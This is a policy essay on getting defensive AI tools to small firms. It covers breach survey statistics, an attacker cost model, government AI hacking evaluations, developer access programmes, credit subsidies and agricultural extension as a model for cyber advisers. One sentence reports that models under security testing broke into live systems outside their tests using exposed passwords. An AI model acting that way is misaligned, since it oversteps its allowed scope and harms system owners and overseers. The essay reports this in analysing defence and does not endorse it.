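# Getting defensive AI to small firms before attackers use it: subsidised access, extension programmes and shared security centres

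## Why small firms are exposed, and what defensive AI could do for them

AI can now find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, which until recently took a trained specialist. The same ability can help defenders fix those weaknesses before attackers use them. Defensive AI is AI used to find and fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions, or respond to them.

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, tend to reach large and well-funded organisations first, partly because developers sometimes restrict the early release of models that are good at hacking. Small firms, defined here as businesses with fewer than 250 staff, get them later, if at all, and seldom employ a security specialist. The policy question is whether public or publicly backed programmes can bring the defensive benefit to small firms during the head start, the time between defenders getting a capability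 and attackers getting a comparable one. A government could pay for firms' access to the models, send advisers to help firms use them, run shared centres that monitor many firms at once, or work through the companies that supply small firms with software and IT. It helps to know first how small firms protect themselves today and why that has mostly been good enough.

### How a small firm protects itself

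Most small firms don't write their own software. They rent email and file storage from a large technology company, buy an accounting or booking package, and rely on whatever antivirus program and firewall came with the equipment. Either someone with another job looks after it all, or the firm pays a managed provider, a company that runs IT or security for other firms.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK government's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, has the newest official figures for Britain. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 UK businesses for it between August and December 2025, excluding sole traders, and asked each for the person most responsible for cyber security. In firms with 1 to 9 staff, that person was an owner, chief executive or other senior manager more than half the time, and held an IT job 3% of the time. One owner of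 a very small firm had asked their grandchildren for advice. In firms with 10 to 49 staff, the person was most often a general office manager.

Smaller firms often use outside providers to make up for a lack of in-house security staff. Some 44% of firms with 1 to 9 staff had an external cyber security provider, as did 64% of those with 10 to 49 and 70% of those with 50 to 249. Among firms with 250 or more staff the share was 42%, probably because they have their own security staff.

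Basic protection is common. Across all businesses, 81% had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had a firewall covering the whole network. The gaps are in measures that need ongoing work. In the table below, the figures for all businesses mostly describe very small firms, because most businesses are very small.

| Practice | All businesses | 50 to 249 staff | 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
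| Risk assessment covering cyber security | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| A list of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| A policy to apply security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Any use of two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. A security update, or patch, fixes a known weakness in software. The patching figure probably makes small firms look a little worse than they are, because a firm whose laptops update automatically could truthfully say it has no patching policy. But automatic updates do not reach everything, and a firm without a list of its equipment will have trouble knowing what they missed.

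### Why weak security used to be tolerable

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and apply patches late. The term describes behaviour rather than size. Their main example is Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, which had a security executive, a full IT department and regular audits. In March 2017, Equifax learned of a serious flaw in open-source software it used. Its staff patched the systems they knew about but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. An earlier internal audit had recommended an accurate inventory of systems and automated patching, but Equifax had finished neither.

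Most organisations like this have never suffered such an attack, which Murphy and Stone attribute to a scarcity of skilled attackers. Before recent AI, a person had to pick the target, find a way in, move through an unfamiliar network and work out what was worth stealing. Few people could do all this, and many of those who could had well-paid software jobs. Attackers also left traces that police used to make arrests, such as reused tools and working hours that pointed to a time zone. It was then fairly reasonable for a firm to neglect security and rely on nobody bothering to attack it.

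The bet can be written as a sum. An attack pays when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is what the attacker gains if it does, and *C* is the cost of trying, including some allowance for the risk of arrest. Take a small firm where *p* is 2% and *G* is 10,000 dollars. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The attack is worth 200 dollars in expectation. If a try costs 2,000 dollars of a specialist's time, the attacker loses 1,800 dollars on average and goes elsewhere. If it costs 150 dollars, the attacker makes 50 dollars on average and has a reason to try every firm like it. The firm itself has changed nothing.

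The attack is profitable whenever *p* exceeds *C*/*G*, which is 20% at the old cost and 1.5% at the new one. To make it unprofitable, the firm has to cut its own *p* from 2% to below 1.5% or reduce *G*, for instance by keeping backups good enough that it would rarely pay a ransom. If *G* fell to 7,000 dollars, the attack would bring in an average of 140 dollars, less than the cost of a try. These are modest improvements, but if the cost of a try fell again to 50 dollars, the threshold would drop to 0.5% and the firm would have to improve again.

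The sum is too simple in at least two ways. First, attackers have limited time. A crew that can manage a hundred break-ins a year picks the hundred most profitable targets, so some firms worth attacking have escaped. Software agents that work without supervision loosen that limit as well as lowering the cost of an attack, so the change is larger than the sum suggests. Second, the attacker's gain can be far smaller than the victim's loss. Murphy and Stone describe WannaCry, a 2017 attack that spread by itself between Windows computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It hit hundreds of thousands of machines and caused more than 4 billion dollars of losses, but victims paid only about 250,000 dollars in ransom, around a dollar a machine or less. A small firm with little worth stealing may therefore still lose a great deal.

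WannaCry also illustrates the other half of Murphy and Stone's argument, which is about speed. Microsoft had released the patch about two months before the attack began, so a firm that applied updates within 14 days had roughly six weeks to spare. It had that long because turning a published fix into a working attack used to be slow, skilled work. Murphy and Stone report that one of them, while building a test of AI hacking, wrote working attacks for several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude Sonnet 3.5 (a model long since overtaken), the public description of each flaw, and the history of changes to the code. If an attack can come a day after the patch, a firm with a 14-day policy can be exposed for 13 days, and matching the good practice of 2025 would not be enough.

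If attackers are holding back to avoid provoking governments, Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint will last. Restraint is harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and attackers misjudge the damage they will do, as in the 2021 attack that interrupted fuel supplies from the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. Such restraint seems even less likely to protect small firms, since a break-in at a 20-person business is unlikely to provoke a government.

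Their case rests mainly on reasoning and on breaches at large organisations, but the record for small firms largely fits it. Phishing, or sending fraudulent messages to trick staff, already took little effort to aim at everyone, and DSIT and the Home Office found that 38% of businesses had experienced it in the previous year. Attacks that need more skill were rare: 3% of businesses had suffered any cyber crime other than phishing, and 1% had suffered ransomware. Small firms therefore faced mostly low-effort attacks, as the sum predicts. Larger firms also reported more breaches (69% of those with 250 or more staff, against 42% of those with 1 to 9), though they are better at noticing them.

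The losses were small too. The median firm that suffered a breach estimated that its worst one cost nothing. Among firms with fewer than 50 staff, the cost at the 95th percentile was 4,000 pounds. These figures are the firms' own estimates, they leave out breaches that nobody noticed, and rare disasters hardly show up in a sample of this size. Still, a manager who looked at these numbers in 2025 could reasonably have spent the money on something else. Murphy and Stone concede that some firms may find a breach cheaper than preventing it. They reply that help will be hardest to hire just after a wave of attacks, that repairs can take years, and that much of the harm from a breach falls on customers and the public, who had no say in the firm's budget. That harm to others is the standard economic argument for spending public money on private firms' security.

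### How far the cost of an attack has fallen

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars in model usage. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

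The 168 dollars cannot be used directly as *C* because of the conditions of the test. The Institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work, and nobody was defending the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error had also given the model an advantage at the start. The figure also leaves out the cost of everything a criminal does besides breaking in, such as choosing victims and collecting the money.

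Of these conditions, the absence of defenders matters least for a small firm. Only 32% of the businesses in the British survey used any security monitoring tool, so an unmonitored network is a fair model of most small firms. Zero Energy was also much better protected than they are. The AI Security Institute's earlier and easier test is a closer match, because it simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it, which at an illustrative 100 dollars an hour gives the 2,000 dollars in the calculation above. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

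The safeguards matter more, because they are the main thing preventing ordinary criminals from achieving this result. But attackers have other tools. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (November 2026), Alexander Martin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that good basic practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) noted that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly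 found flaws. So the cost of attacks has clearly fallen, but the effect on their number is only starting to show. None of this evidence is specific to small firms.

### Which defensive tasks matter to a firm that writes no software

The defensive work AI can do falls roughly into six tasks: reviewing code, keeping an inventory of equipment and software, deciding which patches are urgent, checking how systems are configured, sorting alerts, and responding to intrusions. Large technology companies want all six, but the list looks rather different for a dental practice or a joinery business.

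AI code review, in which a model finds flaws in a program and often writes the fix, gets the most attention but does the least for a small firm directly. Murphy and Stone cite successes at Google and Meta, and expect AI review to reduce the number of flaws per line of new code in the long run. But they also point out that writing fixes was seldom the bottleneck in security. Many attacks succeed long after a fix exists because the victim never installed it. A small firm benefits from its suppliers' code review through patches, and there are now many more of them. In the speech that Martin reported in early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Each patch protects the firms that install it but gives attackers a clue about how to break into the rest, so better code review by suppliers could make things worse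 for a while for a firm that updates late. This problem largely goes away where the supplier runs the software itself, as with most cloud email, because the supplier installs the fix.

A less exciting but more valuable use of AI is keeping an inventory. It can read system logs and network traffic, list every device and program it finds, and keep the list current. Murphy and Stone think this would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten server. In a firm of twenty people, the equivalent might be an old laptop in a storeroom that still accepts remote connections, or a router whose maker no longer issues updates. Only 29% of British businesses have a list of their critical assets, so most small firms would be starting without one.

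Once a firm has an inventory of what it owns, a model can check newly published flaws against it. Much of the benefit comes from ruling out flaws that don't need prompt attention. If the firm runs an affected program but has never turned on the faulty feature, the patch can wait, which saves the office manager time. Without the inventory, the model can give only general advice, so there is little point in buying this service on its own.

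Configuration checks look for mistakes in how a firm has set up good products, such as an account with no second login step, an administrator password shared by six people, or a folder of customer records open to anyone with the link. The evidence for starting with these checks is fairly strong. The NCSC warned that an attacker using AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, over the summer of 2026, AI models undergoing security tests by four large developers got into live systems outside the tests, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed passwords or keys. If the most capable models get in this way, closing these gaps would help a small firm a lot. This rarely requires new equipment, but somebody has to make the changes and deal with complaints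 when logging in takes longer.

Alert sorting means reading the warnings that security software produces and picking out the few that matter. AI may help small firms most here, because they usually have nobody else to do it. The median run in the Zero Energy test took 15.4 hours. An intrusion at that pace, starting at six on a Friday evening, would be over by half past nine on Saturday morning, two days before the office reopened. The NCSC says that current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, although it warns that later ones may be quieter. Easy detection doesn't help a firm that has no monitoring, so somebody has to install the tools that raise alerts before AI can sort them.

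The remaining task is response, which covers cutting an infected computer off from the network, resetting passwords and restoring files. Speed matters a great deal, but so does accuracy, because a program that wrongly shuts down a shop's payment system on a Saturday causes some of the same harm as an attack. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that autonomous AI defence was not yet mature enough to rely on and that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. For now, it is probably sensible to let software take small, reversible steps, such as isolating one laptop, and have it call a person for anything larger. That requires someone to call, and only 21% of British firms with 1 to 9 staff had a formal plan for handling an incident.

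The tasks that matter most to small firms, inventory and network monitoring, are harder to deliver than code review. Murphy and Stone explain that code review transfers easily between companies because they use much the same programming languages. Inventory and monitoring have to fit each company's own systems, which takes time and money at every site, on top of the cost of running a model continuously. They conclude that AI does not change the outlook for organisations that already struggle to find staff and budget for security. That may be too pessimistic for the smallest firms. Equifax's difficulty was decades of software built in-house, whereas an accountancy practice with a popular cloud office package and a dozen ordinary laptops looks much like the next one, so a check written for one should work for thousands. Such checks fit less well where a business depends on old machinery. One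 large British manufacturer told the survey's interviewers that its machines ran on software too old to meet the government's basic security standard. A small workshop with a second-hand cutting machine may well have the same problem and nobody on staff who knows about it.

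## Subsidise access to the models

Subsidising access to the models, through credits, discounts or vouchers, is probably the quickest way for a government to start helping small firms. A developer can add credit to an account in a day, while advisers need training and a monitoring centre needs staff. Speed matters because defenders have only a short head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, included a forecast that many other AI companies would match its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release their models without safeguards against misuse. We have now reached the early end of that range.

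The economic case for a subsidy rests on the harm that a breach does to people outside the firm. As an illustration, a security check might cost 300 dollars, save the firm an average of 200 dollars in losses, and save its customers and suppliers another 400. The check would be worth twice its price in total, but the firm would lose 100 dollars by buying it. A voucher for 150 dollars would turn that loss into a gain of 50. This assumes that the owner knows what the check is worth and that price is the obstacle. Past voucher schemes can help to test both assumptions.

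The computing need not cost much. If each check used as much computing as GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run, which cost $168, checking a million firms once would cost $168 million, excluding the cost of fixing any problems found.

### Who gets the strongest models first

A subsidy only helps if a firm can get the model, and developers restrict access to the models that are best at hacking. Differential access means shaping who can use such a model, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a three-tier framework for this in 2025. Its paper *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends ways for governments to support this approach.

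| Tier | Suited to | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those attackers can already download | Opens the model widely and encourages defenders to use it, for instance with discounts |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Checks who users are, gives them different levels of capability and monitors what they do |
| Deny by default | Capabilities close to those of a national intelligence service | Admits a few vetted defenders, or runs the model for them and passes on the results |

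A developer choosing a tier first tests how well the model can hack. IAPS suggests a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and recommends using the model's highest score in any area, since an attacker would use it for what it does best. The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software, and rates possible users on maturity (how safely and competently they could use the model) and criticality (how much everyone else depends on them). More dangerous models require more mature users.

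Small firms score low on both scales. IAPS would give priority to organisations that are critical and mature, such as the makers of operating systems, and to critical ones that need help, such as energy companies. Independent researchers and others who can improve security for many people come next. In its illustration of managed access to a potentially high-risk model, security providers and software suppliers get access while small businesses face restrictions. This is sensible because an operating-system maker's fix reaches every dental practice that installs the update. But a developer could follow the framework faithfully and never deal with a small firm directly. The measures IAPS recommends to governments include grants, training and technical help, but mainly for state and local governments, critical infrastructure and key sectors.

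### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is close to the restrictive end of the framework. In early April 2026 about 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic picked organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A joinery business would not qualify, but it would receive some of the fixes as patches. Those may take a while, because Anthropic now considers verifying, disclosing and patching flaws to be the bottleneck.

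Anthropic did not present this arrangement as permanent. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but said general release had to wait for safeguards that stop misuse without blocking legitimate work. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards around its hacking abilities. It has kept this division in later versions, offering a model with safeguards to everyone and a less restricted one to organisations that apply and qualify.

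OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, admits more organisations and has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for sensitive jobs, such as proving that a flaw can be exploited or staging a mock attack. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September, including security companies, defence organisations and police forces.

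For a small firm that writes no software, Blue would probably be enough, because listing equipment, checking settings and sorting alerts do not require a model that can write attacks. Such a firm lacks a reason to apply, and someone to use the model once it has access.

### The dispute over tiers

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any rationing of access. It argues that Glasswing unfairly favoured large, well-known companies, many of which also appeared in the first vetted group for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Large firms, unlike small ones, can afford lawyers and lobbyists to get them onto such lists. R Street would let the market decide who uses the best tools.

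It also objects that tiers do not keep capable models away from attackers. Aisle, a start-up that fixes software vulnerabilities, gave eight cheap open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) the code in which Mythos had found its best-known flaws. All eight spotted the main flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model that was already public, scored 66.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. If attackers have nearly the same abilities, restrictions mostly hold back defenders. R Street adds that a defender with equal tools has the advantage, because a bank, for example, can scan its own source code before any attacker sees it, and a patched flaw stays fixed.

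The evidence for parity is weaker than it looks, because Aisle gave its models the relevant code instead of making them find it among millions of lines, and spotting a flaw is only one step of an attack. On complete attacks the gap between models can be very large, as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra in the Zero Energy test. Holding back the newest model therefore seems to delay attackers, even if only by months.

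The misuse argument is also stronger for small firms than for large ones. Anthropic can examine 200 partners one at a time, but nobody can examine millions of small businesses that way, and criminals can register a company cheaply. Small firms need help because their security is poor, but poor security also makes it risky to give them a powerful hacking tool. Attackers already buy illegally resold access to commercial models, and a firm where six people share one administrator password would be an easy place to steal more.

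R Street is right that restrictions can hurt defenders. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos. In practice, the order shut out everyone until July, including defenders in the US and allied countries. A programme that relied on one company's model would have stopped immediately.

Still, the dispute matters less to most small firms than to their suppliers. The bank in R Street's example gains from the strongest model because it has source code to scan, which a dental practice does not. The small firm with the strongest complaint is a software company of perhaps twenty people whose booking package is used by thousands of other businesses. It has code that needs checking but is too obscure to be invited to use the strongest model. Anthropic partly addresses this with Claude Security, a product that uses its public models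 to scan code and suggest patches, and a voucher for that kind of tool would raise few worries about misuse.

### A billion dollars in credits

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed 1 billion dollars to subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States. It aims for them to use the subsidy within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. It presumably costs OpenAI less than a billion in cash, and recipients cannot spend it on a new router or an engineer to install patches.

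OpenAI gives priority to operators of essential services, including water systems and the electric grid, along with state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software. Small firms in general are at the end of the list, under "other organizations with limited security resources". A few belong to a named group, such as a community bank with 40 staff. But OpenAI's invitation to apply mentioned governments, infrastructure operators, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and "supporting organizations", so the owner of a workshop has little reason to think the offer is for them.

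The six-month target probably has the same effect. If only the 2,000 organisations already approved used the credits, each would have to use 500,000 dollars' worth. Using up the billion dollars on small firms would take nearly 6 million of them, at one 168-dollar check each. OpenAI could meet its target far more easily with a few thousand organisations that have a lot of old code to review. A programme meant for small firms would do better to count the firms it helps than the credits they use.

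Later offers have gone to governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the billion-dollar announcement, describes an agreement with the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. OpenAI agreed to drop its usual fee of 15 dollars per user per month and halve usage charges until the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments got the same terms. Every verified government body is also approved for Daybreak Blue at half price, while Red remains available on request at the standard price. On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure.

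The government deal does have two features that a small-firm scheme could copy. Approval is automatic for anyone who proves they belong to the eligible group, and the discount lasts 27 months, long enough to justify building a routine around it. A public agency that already keeps a register of businesses could negotiate something similar, though it would find it harder to confirm that a business is honest than that it exists.

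Halfway through the six months, there seem to be no public figures on how many organisations have applied for the billion dollars or how much of it they have used. Take-up, the share of eligible organisations that use a programme, is therefore unknown.

### Credits after the water attacks

An earlier and much smaller offer gives some idea of what credits can do in an emergency. In late July 2026 attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* that one town's plant stopped and only its water tower saved the supply. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers were remotely tampering with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, causing flooding and loss of pressure. American officials thought Iran was likely behind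 the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The federal cyber security agency, CISA, later counted more than 100 exposed water systems in at least 12 states that attackers had targeted in July. It said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in many cases operators lost access to their networks and several places had temporary water shutoffs. Both accounts can be true if the shutoffs were short.

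OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to 1 million dollars in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used these to review code and system settings, confirm which findings were real, write patches and check that the fixes worked, without interrupting water service. That is a good result if it is typical, but OpenAI has not said how many utilities took part or how much of the credit they used, and there seems to be no independent account.

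It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the attacks. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) described them as "seemingly AI-assisted", but the methods were old. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) described controllers wired straight to a cellular modem, which left them reachable by anyone on the internet, often with their original passwords. CISA advised finding such devices, taking them offline where possible, changing the passwords and installing patches. A model could help find them by reading a network's settings and flagging controllers that should not be there, but somebody at the utility still has to go to the pump house and make the change without stopping the pump. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* similarly noted that many of these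 organisations need more workers who understand the physical systems they are protecting.

Some small firms have similar equipment. A workshop whose cutting machine has a modem for remote servicing by the manufacturer is in much the same position as a rural water plant, and credit for a frontier model would not get the machine's password changed.

The closest thing to a take-up figure comes from a different kind of programme, the Water Watch Center, a help centre for water utilities that opened in August after the attacks. By 23 November, more than 100 systems in 26 states had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is a small share of the tens of thousands of water systems in the United States, even though the attacks had been national news and the centre existed to help these utilities. Small firms, which have had no such scare, would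 probably come forward more slowly.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since its September announcement acknowledged that access is only useful to defenders with training and support. It is pairing credits with guided training in a pilot with the MS-ISAC, which shares security services among American public organisations. Help Net Security noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the first group.

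### Would subsidising a few defenders change the rest?

Even low take-up might be enough if firms that received help influenced the others. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) studied this with an evolutionary game in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*. An evolutionary game is a mathematical model in which players copy others who seem to be doing better instead of working out the best move.

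The game has 100 attackers and 100 defenders. An attacker chooses whether to attack. A defender chooses strong defence, which stands for advanced AI tools and costs more, or weak defence, which stands for basic ones. A defender under attack receives

*d* × *B* − *K* − (1 − *d*) × *W*

where *d* is the chance that the defence holds, *B* is the benefit of staying secure, *K* is the cost of the defence and *W* is the loss if it fails. In the main example strong defence holds 82% of the time and costs 0.41, in arbitrary units, while weak defence holds 75% of the time and costs 0.20. With the other values that Bashir and colleagues chose, the payoffs come out as follows.

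| | Defender's payoff if attacked | Defender's payoff if left alone | Attacker's payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 0.165 | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| Weak defence | 0.188 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Attackers lose when they attack strong defenders, so everyone would be safer if all defenders were strong. But each defender does slightly better with weak defence whatever the attackers do, so defenders drift towards weak defence and the attacks continue.

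Bashir and colleagues then added committed defenders, who always choose strong defence and never copy anyone. They represent government agencies, security vendors and regulated service providers. Others tend to follow their example, but the cost of strong defence pushes them to switch back. When a subsidy covers the committed defenders' whole cost, six of them in a population of 100 are enough to make strong defence and no attacks the most common state.

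To check that the result did not depend on one set of numbers, they ran 10,000 games with random values, concentrating on those where an attacker gains less from attacking a strong defender than a weak one.

| Committed defenders, out of 100 | Share choosing strong defence | Rate of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.134 |
| 6, no subsidy | 81% | 0.108 |
| 100, no subsidy | 100% | 0.091 |
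| 6, subsidised | 99.8% | 0.088 |

Subsidising six defenders cut successful attacks by about a third compared with having no committed defenders. A little over half of that fall came from commitment alone, without any subsidy. Results varied from game to game by more than the difference between the averages.

The number six depends on how close the payoffs are, so this is a weaker argument for a cheap, targeted subsidy than it looks. In the main example, a defender under attack gains only 0.022 by choosing weak defence over strong. Each subsidised defender raises the average payoff of strong defence by 0.0041, so closing the gap takes six. If strong defence cost 0.50 instead of 0.41, the same formula would give 23. Nobody has measured these quantities for real firms, so a government cannot use the model to decide how many firms to subsidise.

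A deeper problem is how the subsidy's effect spreads. The model adds the subsidy's value to the average payoff of strong defence, and ordinary defenders compare that average with what weak defence pays. But an ordinary defender that switches gets no subsidy, pays the full 0.41 and would still do slightly better with weak defence, whether or not the attacks stop. A real owner would probably notice that the firm next door got its tools free. Firms might copy a subsidised neighbour for other reasons, such as learning that the tools work or are easy to use, but the model does not include those.

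With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raises defenders' average welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. This gain of 0.041 is the value of the subsidy averaged over all 100 defenders, and the calculation leaves out the cost of funding it. The model therefore provides no evidence that the subsidy pays for itself.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out budgets and institutions, and that its attackers are identical and never adapt. Adaptive attackers would matter a good deal here, since the falling cost of attacks is the reason for a subsidy. The model also assumes that any defender can adopt strong defence immediately and without staff. An office manager with a free Daybreak account would still have to connect it to the firm's systems, read its findings and persuade colleagues to change how they log in.

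## Send advisers: the extension model

An adviser could do the jobs that a free account leaves to the office manager. An extension programme is a publicly funded network of advisers who visit firms or farms and help them adopt better practice. American agriculture has had one for more than a century, and several smaller schemes already do something similar for cyber security.

### Why a person might matter more than a tool

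Even a routine security fix can take someone a morning, and a stronger AI model would hardly shorten the work. Replacing an administrator password that six people share, for example, means setting up six separate logins, finding out which old program stops working when the password changes, and persuading the colleague who liked things as they were.

Owners may also worry about the wrong threats and so ask a tool the wrong questions. Brooks Woodward, who owns Nichols Lures in Georgia, thought ransomware and outside attackers were the main danger until a student team from the University of Georgia persuaded him that mistakes by his own staff were the more immediate risk (Parry, 2025, *UGA CyberArch Puts Cybersecurity Resources To Work Across The State*).

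Owners also need to trust whoever is offering the help. An owner who gets an unexpected email offering a free security check should probably delete it, because many scams start that way. Woodward accepted the university's offer because it came from a business consultant who had already helped the firm with its accounts and marketing.

Cleaveland (2026), who chairs an international network of university security clinics, takes the argument furthest in *Project Kaleidoscope*, calling the problem "more about humans than it is about technology". Cleaveland doubts that millions of small organisations will stop postponing updates or find time to train their own defensive agents, and cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security programme. The clinics would gain from more funding for people, so Cleaveland has an interest in this view, but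 it fits what happened to the utilities with exposed pumps.

The case for sending advisers is weaker than it was a few years ago, because AI can now explain at any hour which setting to change, and an agent with permission can often change it. An accountancy practice that keeps everything in the cloud may need an adviser for one afternoon, to set up the permissions and settle who answers the phone if something goes wrong, while a workshop with old machinery needs more help.

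### How agricultural extension works

The American system grew out of the work of Seaman Knapp, a former college president who went to Louisiana to sell farmland. Local people told buyers that the soil was poor, and nobody bought. Knapp then subsidised a few good farmers, one in each township, and after two or three years their crops had shown that the land was good.

Knapp later joined the US Department of Agriculture, which set up demonstration farms under paid managers in 1902. He thought they would fail because farmers would say that anyone could do as well with the government's money. In 1903 he tried a different approach in Terrell, Texas, according to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *The History of Extension* (2002). The town's businessmen raised $900 to insure a local farmer, Walter Porter, against loss. Porter farmed about 70 acres following Knapp's instructions,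 kept accounts, and estimated that he had made $700 more than he would have with his old methods.

The method spread as an emergency response to the boll weevil, a cotton-destroying beetle that was moving across Texas. In January 1904 Congress paid for a campaign against it, and Knapp opened an office ten days after the president signed the bill. Within weeks he had hired about 30 agents, mostly men with farming experience, on 60-day appointments at 60 dollars a month. One of them, J. A. Evans, would arrive in a town where he knew nobody, ask for its most progressive man, and have a committee and the money for a demonstration farm within two to four hours. About 7,000 farmers enrolled that year.

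By 1910, about 430 agents served more than 60,000 farmers, or roughly 140 each, according to *Demonstration Work on Southern Farms* (Knapp, 1910). Agents could handle so many because they did not visit them all. They visited "demonstrators" as often as once a month, while "cooperators" received instructions by post and could look at the nearest demonstration farm. Knapp estimated that 30 to 100 people a year came to look at each demonstration farm. The instructions were simple, and he relaxed them when farmers balked. Burning cotton stalks early in the autumn killed the most weevils, but few farmers would do it, so in wetter regions agents let them plough the stalks under instead.

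The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 made the extension system permanent and national. Each state received $10,000 outright and had to match any further federal money. The matching rule followed a precedent from 1906, when Smith County, Texas, got the first full-time county agent by agreeing to pay at least half the salary.

The system still has three levels. The Department of Agriculture distributes federal money and sets priorities. State universities run the programmes, and their experiment stations do the research behind the advice. County agents take that advice to farmers. *The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System* (Bickell, 2024) puts federal funding for 2024 at 561.7 million dollars, a little less than in 2017 after inflation. The main grant still requires a dollar-for-dollar match, and NCHEMS (2026), a higher-education research centre, notes that counties add local taxes and office space.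 NIFA, the department's extension agency, reports an office in or near almost all of the 3,000 US counties. Agents live where they work, and what they hear from residents shapes later research.

That flow of information back to researchers would be valuable in security, and a voucher does not provide it. If forty advisers report that one booking package stops working when a firm turns on two-factor authentication, a public agency can take the problem to the supplier. The equivalent of a research station would be a laboratory that tests AI tools on typical small-firm equipment before any adviser uses them.

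Demonstration is harder to copy, because firms can't see the break-ins a neighbour avoided the way farmers could see a bigger cotton crop. A demonstration firm would have to show other things, such as how many hours the changes took and whether staff put up with them. It might also show a lower bill, since the advice Woodward took saves his firm 200 dollars a month.

### Triage, translation and distribution

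The most developed argument for providing people as well as AI access is in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), by Ee and Kraprayoon, two researchers who helped coin the term "differential access". They compare restrictions on frontier models to a Covid-19 lockdown, which delays the disease without curing anyone. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker and many elderly people did not take them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon think defenders could waste their head start in the same way. They estimate from past trends that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months.

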